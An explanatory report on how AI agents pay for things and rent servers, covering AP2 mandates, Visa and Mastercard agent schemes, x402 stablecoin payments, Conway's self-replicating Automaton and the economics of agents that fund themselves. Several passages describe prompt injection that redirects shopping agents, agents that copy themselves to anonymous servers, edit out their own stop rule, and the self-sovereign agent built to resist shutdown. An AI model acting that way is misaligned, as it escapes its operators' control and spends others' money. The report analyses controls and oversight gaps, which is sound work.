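The wallets were also largely a plan when Cloudflare announced them. The Defiant's *Cloudflare Launches Stablecoin Wallets for AI Agents, Opens cloudflare.pay Handles* reported that users could only reserve a name at first, and that funding and agent spending would follow "in the coming months". *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported that by 30 September the Monetization Gateway, the counterpart system for sellers, was in a closed beta for eligible US buyers and sellers.

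## How card networks and banks check a purchase made by an agent

Spending limits like Stripe's work only with sellers that have joined the scheme. Elsewhere, an agent that pays by card has to use an ordinary online checkout, where merchants and banks have tried for years to block bots. Thieves use bots to test stolen card numbers, so fraud systems treat signs of automation as signs of fraud. An agent shopping on its user's instructions shows the same signs, and the merchant can't see that the user authorized it.

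Websites have traditionally recognised bots by their IP address and the name they give themselves. Lohe and Allen point out in *Securing agentic commerce*, a post on Cloudflare's blog, that a bot can fake both. Merchants lose purchases by honest agents if they block all automated visitors, but they let in bots run by thieves if they admit any program that claims to be a shopping agent.

Payment firms have started to call the missing step a know-your-agent check. In September 2026, Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, part of the Chinese payments company Ant Group, described it as three questions: "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?" (Gordon, 2026, *'Know your agent'*, Fortune). A useful check also has to establish the limits of the authorisation, since an agent allowed to rent one server may not be allowed to rent a hundred. Google's Agent Payments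 Protocol (AP2) deals mainly with those limits, while Visa and Mastercard began with the agent's identity.

### How AP2 records a purchase

Google launched AP2 in September 2025 with support from more than 60 firms. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes the original design, which used signed records, called mandates, of the user's request, the final basket and the payment. Version 0.2, published in April 2026, rearranged these records. Google also handed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in and proving identity.

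The current version has a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent buys, and a Payment Mandate, which covers how it pays. Each starts as an open mandate, which sets limits, and ends as a closed mandate for one particular order. The mandates rely on digital signatures: the holder of a private key signs a record, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has changed. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out these steps for a purchase made while the user is away:

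1. The agent drafts the open mandates, which state what it may buy and how much it may spend.
2. The user reads them on a "trusted surface", such as a wallet app, and approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The app signs the mandates and includes the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them.
3. The agent fills a basket with a merchant, and the merchant signs the contents and the price.
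4. The agent signs closed mandates for that basket. Both contain a hash of the merchant's signed record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the basket.
5. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, the firm that holds the user's payment details. If the order is within the limits, the firm issues a payment token.
6. The merchant compares the basket with the Checkout Mandates and passes the token to its payment processor, which checks that the token belongs to this basket.
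7. The processor and the merchant return signed receipts.

If the user is present, they approve the final basket directly and the agent doesn't need open mandates. A merchant that can't tell whether an order meets the user's conditions can ask for the user to come back and confirm it.

AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The protocol therefore treats every AI model as a possible attacker. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* bars the trusted surface from using an AI model and requires ordinary code to do every verification, even at a merchant that uses an agent to talk to customers. This is a sound basis for a control because it doesn't depend on the agent behaving well.

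The signing in the second step can be arranged in two ways. In one, an outside issuer, such as a bank, gives the user a digital credential that works with many agents. In the other, the company that supplies the agent signs for the user after getting approval, and merchants have to trust each such company separately. AP2 requires that company to keep its signing key out of the agent's reach. Otherwise, the agent could write its own permissions, which would be a more serious problem than being able to raise its own spending limit.

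### Visa's and Mastercard's agent schemes

AP2 relies on other systems to determine which agents a merchant should deal with. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay are two such systems, and both build on Web Bot Auth, a method Cloudflare proposed for signing web requests. A developer registers an agent with the card network, which lists the agent's public key in a directory. The agent then signs its requests to a merchant's website and includes a tag showing whether it is browsing or paying.

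The merchant, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, looks up the key and checks the signature. Each signature carries a start time, an expiry time and a number that the agent uses only once, so a thief can't copy a request and send it again. In Lohe and Allen's example, the signature is valid for an hour. Cloudflare also plans a setting that lets every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard past a site's other bot defences. That would be convenient for merchants, but it would give thieves a strong reason to steal a registered agent's private key.

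Visa published its protocol in October 2025. According to Visa, the signed messages can show that a trusted agent wants to look at or buy a specific product, and whether the consumer already has an account with the merchant. They can also include payment details. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that merchants check signatures against Visa's registry of approved agents. Visa's list doesn't include a spending limit signed by the user, so any limit has to come from elsewhere, such as the payment token.

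Mastercard instructs merchants to run similar checks on the agent's signature, the link to the customer's account and the signature on the payment data. In March 2026 the company added Verifiable Intent, a record of the user's limits that it developed with Google and designed to work with AP2. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) describes three layers of signatures. The card issuer or another credential provider vouches for the user for about a year. The user then signs limits for the agent, which last between 24 hours and 30 days. Finally, the agent signs the details of one purchase, with a signature valid for about five minutes.

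| | Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Mastercard Agent Pay with Verifiable Intent |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent is it? | Signature checked against Visa's registry | Signature checked against Mastercard's directory |
| For whom is it acting? | Data that link it to a merchant's existing customer | An identity token, and a credential tied to the user's card and device |
| Within what limits? | Not part of the signed information listed above | User-signed limits on amount, payee and merchant |
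| Status in 2026 | Specification and sample code open to merchants and developers in late November | Merchant checks published; Verifiable Intent still a draft (v0.1) in April |

Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes an agent with a valid signature as coming from "a trustworthy source". That description refers to the agent's registration and gives little indication of whether a given order is sensible. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026) promised in March that Mastercard would build Verifiable Intent into Agent Pay "in the coming months". Demand may be slow to follow, since Mastercard also reports that only one in ten people are willing to let an agent complete a purchase on its own.

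### A $50 server order that goes wrong

Suppose a user lets an agent spend up to $50 to rent a server. Under AP2, the open Payment Mandate could set a maximum of $50 and name one hosting company as the only permitted payee. The open Checkout Mandate could name the same company and list one acceptable server plan. While comparing prices, the agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to order something else. Whether the mandates would block that order depends on what the agent tries to buy and how precisely the user set the limits.

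| What the agent orders | Credential provider | Merchant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An $80 server from the approved company | Refuses, because the price is over $50 | Receives no token | Blocked |
| A $45 gift card from another shop | Refuses, because the payee isn't approved | Receives no token | Blocked |
| A $45 software licence from the approved company | Accepts | Refuses, because the item isn't listed | Blocked |
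| The same licence, when the user listed no items | Accepts | Accepts | Goes through |
| The listed server, to run an attacker's program | Accepts | Accepts | Goes through |

The agent's signature is valid in every row and proves that the authorised agent placed the order, which is true even when someone has misled the agent. The merchant's signature is also valid, and proves what the merchant offered and at what price. Only the limits the user signed can stop the order, and only if the order falls outside them.

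Stopping the licence order in the third row depends on the merchant's honesty. A credential provider sees the amount and the payee, but for privacy it ordinarily receives only a hash of the basket, so it can't tell a server from a software licence. Only the merchant compares the basket with the user's list, and if the merchant planted the instruction, it has a strong motive to skip that check. The signed records would later show that the merchant had sold something the user hadn't listed, which would help in a dispute but wouldn't stop the payment.

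A precise list also takes work to write. AP2 matches items by product code and rejects a basket with one extra item. The user therefore has to know the code of the server plan they want, and finding it is much of the agent's job. A vague description gives the agent more freedom but is harder to enforce. Under Verifiable Intent, software checks the amount, payee and merchant, while Mastercard treats details such as product name and size as "informational context".

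No list of products would catch the purchase in the last row, because the agent bought exactly what the user had approved. The mandate covers the rental but not what the server does afterwards. An individual contributor to the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, notes in a draft that Verifiable Intent's limits describe the transaction but not the circumstances around it, and proposes further conditions, such as whether the source of funds has enough money. These conditions could prevent some bad purchases, but it is much harder to write a software test for a user's purpose.

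One test of AP2 suggests that misleading an agent isn't difficult. In *Whispers of Wealth*, a study that Valentin summarises in *The Agent Economy*, researchers attacked agents that used the protocol. Hidden instructions changed how products were ranked for the agent every time, and direct instructions exposed data from other accounts in 20% of cases. Valentin doesn't say how many attempts the researchers made, and a changed ranking doesn't necessarily lead to a bad purchase. He also works for Splunk, which sells tools for monitoring agents. Still, the results fit AP2's own assumption about prompt injection and support Valentin's distinction between a purchase that follows the protocol and a decision that serves the user.

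A limit of $50 on each order also doesn't limit the total. AP2 has a separate budget limit for repeated payments, which requires someone to keep a running total. For a mandate meant for one order, AP2 forbids the agent from signing a second order until it has a receipt rejecting the first. Credential providers, card networks and processors may reject overlapping orders, but AP2 doesn't require them to. If it did, the control would no longer depend on software run by the agent's side. The documentation defines the maximum per order in cents, but one example gives it as 100.50, apparently in dollars. If one company wrote 5000 to mean $50 and another read the figure as dollars, the limit would become $5,000.

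A $50 mandate works well for a prepaid server with a fixed price. With a metered account, the refusal may come after the agent has already used the computing power, as with any declined card. A mandate also would not have stopped the DN42 agent, which launched machines with its AWS key and made no new card purchase for each one.

AP2 does allow tighter rules for computing power, because anyone can define a new kind of limit by specifying its name, format and test. A cloud provider could accept mandates that cap the number of vCPUs, exclude GPUs or set a shutdown time, and enforce them through its quotas. A merchant that doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as failed, so a mandate with these limits would be useless at providers that hadn't adopted them. This is safer than ignoring an unrecognised limit, but it gives users a reason to leave such limits out.

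### Who pays for a mistake

The schemes produce evidence about a disputed purchase, but they don't determine who bears the loss. Fourez writes that a clear audit trail will let the parties resolve disputes "quickly and fairly", but Mastercard's Verifiable Intent specification excludes dispute resolution. AP2 also excludes it but specifies how to check that the mandates and receipts belong together. Its documentation suggests that a card network could compare what the user signed with what the user now disputes.

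That comparison can work against the user. In the licence example where the user listed no items, the records would show a valid mandate, an approved merchant and a price under $50. The user could say somebody had tricked the agent, but the merchant could show that it delivered what an authorised agent ordered. A signed mandate would also have weakened the DN42 operator's case for a refund.

It is unclear how two US rules on unauthorised payments apply to purchases made by an AI agent. The Truth in Lending Act limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumer accounts, generally doesn't protect against transfers by a person the customer gave access to, until the customer tells the bank to stop them. Software isn't a person in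 law, but a bank could reasonably argue that a customer who gave an agent access had authorised its purchases. Regulation E doesn't cover business accounts, so it wouldn't help a company whose agent had overspent on servers.

Under European rules, the question arises earlier, when the user approves the payment. The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) generally requires customers to authenticate an online payment in a way that ties their approval to a specific amount and payee. An open mandate, however, may give only a maximum amount and a list of possible payees. AP2's glossary and Verifiable Intent's documents both mention the requirement, but Mastercard says it does not claim that the Verifiable Intent specification complies.

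Public statements in 2026 were mostly about recognising agents and keeping control of them. According to Gordon, the International Monetary Fund said in an April note that an agent can give different answers to the same prompt, while payment systems depend on predictable rules and "clear accountability structures". On 6 September, Ant International announced that it was working with Visa and Mastercard on a way for card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces to recognise each other's trusted agents. They are using BuildFin.ai, an industry platform convened by the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank. Shared recognition would spare developers from registering separately with every network, but it wouldn't settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake.

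Banks may also see the problem differently from the companies building the protocols. Benson Wong, head of digital at JPMorgan Private Bank, said at the event where Bian spoke that he had never seen an agent's technology cause a bad outcome, and that in his experience the trouble came from processes, compliance and controls. This is one banker's experience, but the DN42 operator's overly broad key is consistent with it.

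### Agents without an operator

Every signature in these schemes leads back to a person or a company. Somebody has to approve the open mandate, and a card network has to accept the agent's developer. An agent with no operator has no one to vouch for it, so it can't obtain a valid mandate of its own. It could pass the checks only if a person lent it their name and card, and that person would be responsible for the bill.

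An agent whose operator has lost interest could keep paying for a while with permissions it already has. Under Verifiable Intent, the user's limits expire after 30 days at most, after which the agent needs new approval. AP2 recommends the shortest period that allows the agent to finish its task, and the sample mandates in its documentation last an hour. But AP2 also allows recurring payments, with an example of 12 monthly ones, which could keep a small server running for a year. Requiring the user to renew any mandate for computing power every month would shorten the time an abandoned agent could keep paying, with little extra work for an operator who still wanted the agent.

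These checks apply only when the seller asks for a mandate or a registered signature. AP2 includes an error message for sellers that don't support mandates. The purchase can then fall back to an ordinary checkout, where an agent with a plain card number faces the usual bot detection and bank checks. A cloud provider could close this gap by refusing automated purchases without a signed mandate, but it would also turn away legitimate scripts and agents from small developers who hadn't registered with a card network. The rule also wouldn't affect sellers that take stablecoins and don't ask for a mandate.

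## Servers sold for stablecoins without an account: x402 and Conway

Some sellers of computing services take stablecoins directly from software, without requiring a card or a mandate. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes x402 as the most widely deployed protocol for such payments. Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, created x402, and Cloudflare plans to use it in its wallets for agents.

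A stablecoin wallet consists of an address, which works like an account number, and the private key that controls it. Any program can generate both in a moment without anyone's permission. The balances are on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Most x402 payments use USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by the US firm Circle, and many run on Base, Coinbase's blockchain network.

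A purchase takes five steps:

1. The agent asks a seller's server for something, such as ten minutes on a machine.
2. The server answers with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", and gives the price, the coin it accepts and the address to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to move that amount to that address.
4. The agent repeats the request with the signed authorisation attached.
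5. A go-between called a facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network fee, and the seller delivers.

The authorisation covers a single payment, so a dishonest seller can't reuse it as it could a card number. *Hardening x402* (2026) points out that each payment also sends the seller and the facilitator a web address, a description and a reason in plain text. A facilitator could therefore refuse a payment because of the stated reason, though that reason may be false.

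Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* proposes a variant in which the agent signs a promise to pay later. The seller checks the signature against a public key in a directory, so the agent needs some of the lasting identity that ordinary x402 doesn't require.

### What drops out of an ordinary rental

Browser Use, which rents out web browsers in the cloud, tells customers in *x402 (pay-per-request)* that they need no sign-up, credit card or API key, because "Your wallet is your identity". Browserbase sells browser sessions by the minute on similar terms. Customers don't need the email address, phone code, CAPTCHA or card required to open an AWS account, and no bank decides whether to approve the charge.

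AWS issues its customers' keys and can revoke them, whereas an x402 customer generates its own key and the seller can only refuse to deal with that key's address. The protocol also has no quota. A seller can limit how many machines one wallet rents, but this is weaker than a quota for a verified customer because wallets are free to create.

Sellers have a commercial reason to accept this, since a stablecoin payment arrives before the service and can't be charged back.

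One control, the spending cap, becomes stricter because an agent can't spend more than its wallet holds, and this limit doesn't depend on delayed billing data.

The missing identity check matters most for an agent without an operator. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports tests in which AI models managed many of the steps needed to copy themselves to new machines, including starting servers at cloud providers, but struggled particularly with identity verification. Newer models may do better at that step, but even a weak model can skip it if the seller doesn't ask for identification.

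### How much money moves through x402

Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million x402 payments made on Base between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026. They were worth $44.1 million in total, an average of about 32 cents each. The ledger records addresses and amounts, but not who controls a wallet or whether an AI model, an ordinary script or a person started the payment.

To find out how much of this was real trade, Ling and colleagues checked whether the money ever left the payer's control. They traced each wallet to its first funder, grouped wallets that shared a source, and followed the coins through each group.

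| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal: payer and payee belong to the same linked group | 63.78% | 16.83% |
| Unattributed: the money goes outside any group they could identify | 15.02% | 29.09% |

In one internal group, a funder put in $10,000 and supplied 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to a single address. That address sent 98% of what it received back to the funder. Inflating the count this way costs the wallets' owner almost nothing because facilitators pay the network fees, which came to about a quarter of a cent per payment. But internal payments aren't necessarily fake, since a company that holds wallets for many customers' agents could produce the same pattern.

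Only $187,861 demonstrably went from an unlinked payer to a service in the main x402 catalogue. Independent demand was therefore between that figure and $20.3 million, the value of all payments that aren't provably fictitious. At the assumed price of $3 an hour for an H100, the lower figure would have paid for about nine of these GPUs running throughout the period, and the upper one for about 1,000. Both figures include every kind of service, from data to web searches, so they don't show how much computing power agents bought. The catalogue's 25,163 offers on Base used only 811 payment addresses, of which 249 had ever earned at least $10.

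Other counts also show a lot of artificial traffic. Four Pillars reports that the data firm Artemis classed an average of 63.94% of transactions between November 2025 and February 2026 as gamed, but Artemis doesn't publish its full method. CryptoRank cites three figures for x402 volume over the same 30 days: $24 million from the protocol's own website, about $3 million from one data firm and under $2 million from Artemis. According to The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*, Visa and Artemis found that about 4,000 wallets accounted for around 90% of the adjusted volume.

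The value of payments has since fallen, if a later count is comparable. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, found 11.6 million payments on Base, worth $639,049, in the 30 days to early August 2026. That is about a fifth fewer payments and 86% less value than Ling and colleagues' 30-day averages of 14.6 million payments and $4.7 million. Jin and colleagues used a shorter list of facilitators, which may explain part of the difference. The 16,892 buyers they counted spent an average of $38 each, enough for a few small servers for a month or about 13 hours on one H100.

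### Conway and Automaton

Conway, which launched in February 2026, sells the servers themselves this way. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) describes Conway Cloud as a marketplace for Linux servers and AI models that takes stablecoins and requires no account or KYC check. Conway also sells domain names. Its founder, who writes under the name Sigil, announced it on 17 February together with Automaton, an open-source agent that Sigil called the first AI to earn its own existence and replicate without a human.

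*Automaton*, Conway Research's description of its own project, explains how the agent is supposed to work. When it first starts, the agent generates a wallet and obtains access to Conway Cloud. It then runs in a loop, checking its balance and choosing what to do next. When money runs low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks. When the balance reaches zero, it stops. An agent that does well can start another server, fund a new wallet and write the first instructions for a copy of itself.

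The copies share the same money, so a balance that would run one agent for 30 days runs three for ten, unless the copies earn something. Automaton can edit most of its own code, so it might remove a rule that makes it stop when the balance reaches zero, but a seller that isn't paid can still switch off the server.

A human makes the first decision in running Automaton and normally the first payment, even if nobody approves the later ones, so the claim that it needs no human is too strong. A person installs the program, names the agent, writes its first instructions and gives a creator's address. The software also includes a tool for that person to add money.

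There is much less evidence about what these agents have achieved. The project's description gives no figures for how many have run, what they earned or how long they lasted. Sigil reported buying more servers because Conway Cloud was expanding, but didn't say by how much. Three days after the launch, Christopher wrote that nobody had yet verified whether it worked at any meaningful scale. SourcePulse's *automaton by Conway-Research* counted 4,524 stars for the code on GitHub about three months after the project began. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest in the code rather than how many people run it.

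Automaton also registers each agent in a public registry built on the ERC-8004 standard, which held 386,665 identities when Jin and colleagues checked it in August. That total isn't a count of running agents, because most entries are unrelated to Conway and many may be inactive. Jin and colleagues sampled 605 wallets from the registry's providers of software tools and found that 160 had sent no successful transactions that year.

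*An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*, by the developer vmxd, retells a user's report of a 14-day run in which an agent completed 276 goals, spent $39.26 on its model and earned nothing. vmxd doesn't name the software, but the software's advertised purpose matches Automaton's almost word for word. The agent had no customers, so it wrote unsolicited proposals and lists of possible clients. vmxd praises the engineering but argues that it automated spending money, which is much easier to automate than finding paying customers.

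The other account is Tiphis's post in *Surviving as an AI Agent*, supposedly written by an agent on Conway Cloud. According to the post, the agent had run for more than 230 hours, had about $7.61 left and had made 371 copies of itself for short tasks, with no copies still running. The post lists several ways to earn money, including tips for articles, but doesn't include any income figures. It ends with a request for tips, and nobody has independently confirmed its figures.

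If both accounts are accurate, Automaton can run for a week or two on money from a person and can start copies of itself. Neither account describes an agent that earned enough to cover its own costs. A separate service, build or die, runs agents until their deposit is gone. Its page *The Graveyard* lists 66 agents that have stopped, some because a user shut them down, but a list of stopped agents can't show what share survived.

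Agents don't need x402 to buy servers without an account. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software that rents servers with Bitcoin and starts new copies of itself according to inherited economic settings. The researchers ran the real code against replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server market, which tests whether the design works but not whether real sellers would tolerate it.

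### Who can still refuse

An agent that pays by wallet still depends on several companies and usually on at least one person.

| Party | What it can refuse | What it usually knows |
|---|---|---|
| Server seller | To start a machine or keep it running | Wallet address, IP address and usage |
| Model supplier | Access to a hosted model | The reseller's identity and the text sent to the model |
| Facilitator | To submit the payment | Both addresses, the amount and the stated purpose |
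| Stablecoin issuer | Any transfer to or from a frozen address | The public ledger and its own direct customers |
| Exchange | To convert between coins and bank money | Its customer's verified identity |
| Wallet company, if it holds the key | To sign payments | Who opened the wallet |
| First funder | To add more money | What the agent was for |

The server seller has the most direct control because it can switch off the machine immediately. But a seller that attracts customers by asking no questions has little reason to look for agents without an operator.

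Conway Cloud's list of models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, which belong to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each developer could cut off its model for every Conway agent by refusing to serve Conway. Singling out one agent would be harder, because the requests reach the developer through a reseller. The list also included Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that another host could supply.

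Circle can freeze USDC because the program that records the coins lets it block an address. A blocked address can't send or receive USDC, which also rules out x402 payments. In August 2022 Circle froze coins at addresses that the US Treasury had sanctioned in connection with Tornado Cash, a service that hid where coins came from. But Circle has to know which address to block and have grounds to block it. An operator who has merely lost control of an agent can't count on a freeze, and an agent that spends its money within hours may leave nothing to freeze. Bitcoin has no issuer, so nobody can freeze it in this way.

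Tracing the money back may lead to a person more reliably. Ling and colleagues found three wallets that had made about 27 million payments to themselves in November 2025, and traced their first funds to the exchanges Binance and Gate. The ledger doesn't contain the names of the customers who withdrew the money, but the exchanges' records normally would. Investigators could use the same method to find whoever first funded an agent, though that person can't take the money back without the wallet's key.

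### Rules on issuers, exchanges and sellers

US law places most of the duties on the companies that handle money. The GENIUS Act of July 2025, the first federal law on payment stablecoins, treats their issuers as financial institutions under anti-money-laundering law. Issuers must verify their customers, report suspicious activity and be technically able to block or freeze transfers when the law requires it. The Act gave regulators until 18 July 2026 to write the rules, and it takes effect no later than 18 January 2027.

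An issuer's customers are the people and firms that buy coins from it or redeem them, so an agent that receives USDC from its operator is ordinarily not a customer. The effect on agents therefore depends heavily on how much the implementing rules require issuers to monitor transfers between other people's wallets. Strict monitoring could catch more agents, but an issuer would have to judge millions of payments of a few cents each without knowing who was behind them.

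US exchanges and companies that hold wallet keys for customers must already run anti-money-laundering programmes and identify their customers. An agent with no operator can't honestly pass those checks, but an operator can pass them and then send coins to a wallet the agent controls.

Federal money-transmission rules generally exclude a US firm that sells its own servers for stablecoins, because it accepts payment only as part of selling something else. Taking USDC therefore doesn't by itself oblige the firm to check who its customers are. The firm still has to comply with sanctions, and the Treasury's sanctions list includes some cryptocurrency addresses. A facilitator that only passes on signed payments may also fall outside the money-transmission rules, because it never holds the coins.

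The EU has similar rules. Under its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), only a bank or a licensed electronic-money institution may issue a stablecoin pegged to a single currency. Exchanges and companies that hold customers' wallets need a licence too, and the last transition period for existing firms ended on 1 July 2026. Since December 2024, these firms have had to collect the names of the sender and the recipient for transfers of any size. When a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from a wallet that no such firm holds, the firm must also check whether the customer controls that wallet.

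A payment from a wallet the agent controls to one the seller controls involves no such firm, so the transfer rule doesn't apply. If the seller receives the money in an account at an exchange, the exchange has to ask who sent it. The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, bans crypto firms from keeping anonymous accounts. Its list of businesses that must check customers includes crypto firms, estate agents and professional football clubs, but not companies that rent out servers.

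Sellers in Europe have other duties that are hard to meet when the customer is an anonymous wallet. VAT rules require a seller of digital services to establish which country a consumer is in, usually from evidence such as a billing address, bank details or an IP address. With a wallet payment, the seller gets only the IP address. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive also requires member states to make companies that register domain names collect and verify the owner's contact details. This affects Conway's domain product but not its servers.

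### Small payments and the objections to them

The main argument for x402 is that card fees are too high for small payments. Jin and colleagues cite Stripe's standard US card fee of 2.9% plus 30 cents. On their average x402 payment of 5.5 cents, that fee would be more than five times the payment. Cards are therefore impractical for an agent that buys one search or one page of data at a time, unless the seller combines many purchases into one bill, which requires an account.

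This argument is weaker for servers. The card fee is about 45 cents, or 9%, on a $5 monthly server and about 3% on $100 of computing power. Sellers can also take one card payment in advance and deduct each minute of use from it. The stronger reasons to buy a server with stablecoins are that the customer needs no bank, shares no card data and can start within seconds. These advantages help honest customers whom banks serve badly, as well as agents that no bank would accept.

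Wallets also create new ways to lose money. *Hardening x402* cites a catalogue of weaknesses, including overpayments that drain a wallet and prompt injections that lead to fraudulent payments. Jin and colleagues classified 377 problems that developers had reported in related projects and found that missing security controls were the most common, at 31%. A victim has no card issuer to ask for a refund. A small balance limits the loss, which favors the prepaid allowances that Cloudflare plans over giving an agent the key to its owner's main wallet.

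Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected to Conway's purpose more than to its payment method. Christopher reports that Buterin called agents that lengthen the feedback loop between people and AI a step in the wrong direction, and argued that Ethereum should provide guardrails for them. The developer Nader Dabit replied that crypto has always advanced through strange experiments whose value became clear only later. Christopher accepts both points and would like to see such agents tested in controlled settings. Those tests would also show how long the agents last and what they earn, which Conway's public launch has not shown.

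Lawmakers could require server sellers to identify customers who spend more than a set amount, however they pay. With a threshold of $1,000 a month, an agent on a $10 server would stay anonymous, while one renting an H100 at $3 an hour would reach the limit after about 14 days. Sellers would have to count linked wallets together, as Ling and colleagues did, or an agent could stay under the threshold by splitting its payments among several wallets. The rule would let honest users keep buying cheap services anonymously, but it would also miss any agent that runs on a small server and buys its model's output elsewhere.

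## Can an agent earn enough to pay for its own computing?

An agent with a stablecoin wallet can rent a server without giving a name, but can keep it only while its money lasts. Qu and colleagues describe what the agent would need to earn and what else it would need to survive in their April 2026 model of the "self-sovereign agent".

Qu and colleagues define this as a persistent AI system that obtains and allocates the resources for its own operation, and that plans and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. It has four properties: operational independence (it works without real-time human oversight), resource autonomy (it gets and spends money or computing credits without a fixed human sponsor), persistence (it can move or copy itself so that no single party can easily shut it down), and adaptive capability (it changes its behaviour and tools as conditions change).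 The agent doesn't have to be conscious or choose its own goals. They assume it keeps pursuing an objective set by its developer, such as making money.

An agent could acquire these properties in stages, which the paper arranges as four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks using an operator's accounts and money | The operator ends the process or revokes a credential |
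| 2. Self-funding | Earn enough to cover its running costs | The host switches off its machine, whatever its balance |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Start copies on new machines and pass on its keys and memory | Hosts shut copies down faster than new ones start |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Test and install changes to its own code and strategy when platforms block it | No single company or authority, according to Qu and colleagues |

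Conway's Automaton has features meant for all four levels, but no published account shows it earning enough to reach the second.

### The cost condition

An agent reaches the second level when its expected revenue at least equals its operating costs over some period, such as a week:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is the agent's revenue, and E[R] is its expected value, the average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probability. The five costs are:

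- C_inf, inference: running the AI model, either by paying a host for each token or by running the model on GPUs.
- C_tool, tools: outside services such as paid data, search or image generation.
- C_cloud, cloud: the server and storage on which the agent's own program runs.
- C_tx, transactions: fees for moving cryptocurrency.
- C_retry, retries: work and purchases wasted on failed attempts.

If an agent rents GPUs to run its own model, the rent could count as an inference cost or a cloud cost, but it should be counted only once.

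Qu and colleagues cite one figure for cost and one for income, which together allow a rough test. The cost comes from the Chinese company MiniMax, which says its M2.5 model costs $1 an hour to run continuously at 100 tokens per second. The income comes from a LinkedIn post by Luis Benavides, who reported that his agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly 10 cents a post. If an agent earned that much while running M2.5 all week, it would have:

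$200 − (168 hours × $1) = $32

This surplus would disappear if the cost rose 19% or income fell 16%, and it doesn't account for the other four costs. A server at $10 a month adds about $2 a week, and repeating a tenth of the model's work adds $17. That leaves about $13 for tools and transaction fees.

The figure of $1 an hour also assumes that the agent reads fairly little. VentureBeat lists the fast version at $2.40 per million output tokens and $0.30 per million input tokens. At full speed, the model produces 360,000 output tokens an hour, which cost 86 cents and leave 14 cents for about 450,000 input tokens. Agents often send the model their whole working history at each step. If an agent made 60 requests an hour, each with 50,000 tokens of history, it would send three million tokens, and the hourly cost would rise to about $1.76. The week would then cost $296, and the agent would lose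 $96 unless the host discounted repeated text.

However, MiniMax says the model costs $0.30 an hour when it runs at half the speed. At that price a week costs about $50, and the agent would still make a profit if its income fell by more than half. It could also stop calling the model when it had no work, and pay only for its small server. Whether a hosted agent can cover its costs therefore depends heavily on how much text it processes for each dollar it earns.

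The income figure is the weakest part of the calculation. Benavides reported it himself, and it covers a single week. Qu and colleagues don't say what his agent cost to run or which model it used. They present it as an example of a possible revenue source and acknowledge that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves over long periods.

### The same test with eight rented GPUs

The result is very different for an agent that runs a large open-weight model on its own rented machine. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracks posted prices at 75 providers and gives a November 2026 median of $1.60 per GPU-hour for the group of chips that includes the H100 and H200. Eight such GPUs for a week cost:

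8 × $1.60 × 168 hours = $2,150

This is nearly 11 times the $200 income. The price depends heavily on the seller. Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, a post for the GPU marketplace Akash, cites a market median of about $3.39 an hour for the H100 alone, which would make the weekly cost about $4,560. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists AWS's price for a prepaid machine with eight H100s as $47.757 an hour, or $8,023 a week.

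The table shows the agent's weekly profit or loss, counting only the cost of running the model.

| Set-up | Weekly cost | Result at $200 income | If cost rises 20% | If income falls 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted M2.5, 100 tokens per second | $168 | +$32 | −$2 | −$8 |
| Hosted M2.5, 50 tokens per second | $50 | +$150 | +$140 | +$110 |
| Eight GPUs at the $1.60 median | $2,150 | −$1,950 | −$2,380 | −$1,990 |
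| Eight H100s from AWS, prepaid | $8,023 | −$7,823 | −$9,428 | −$7,863 |

A modest change would alter the outcome only in the first row. The eight-GPU machine would cost about $1,850 a week even at $1.38 per GPU-hour, the lowest H100 price in IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026).

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent with its own GPUs, because a machine of that size can answer many requests at once. Eleven agents sharing it could cover the $2,150 if each earned $200. Hosts can sell a model for $1 an hour because they also spread each machine over many customers. But the agent would have to find 11 times as much paid work, while the host already has customers.

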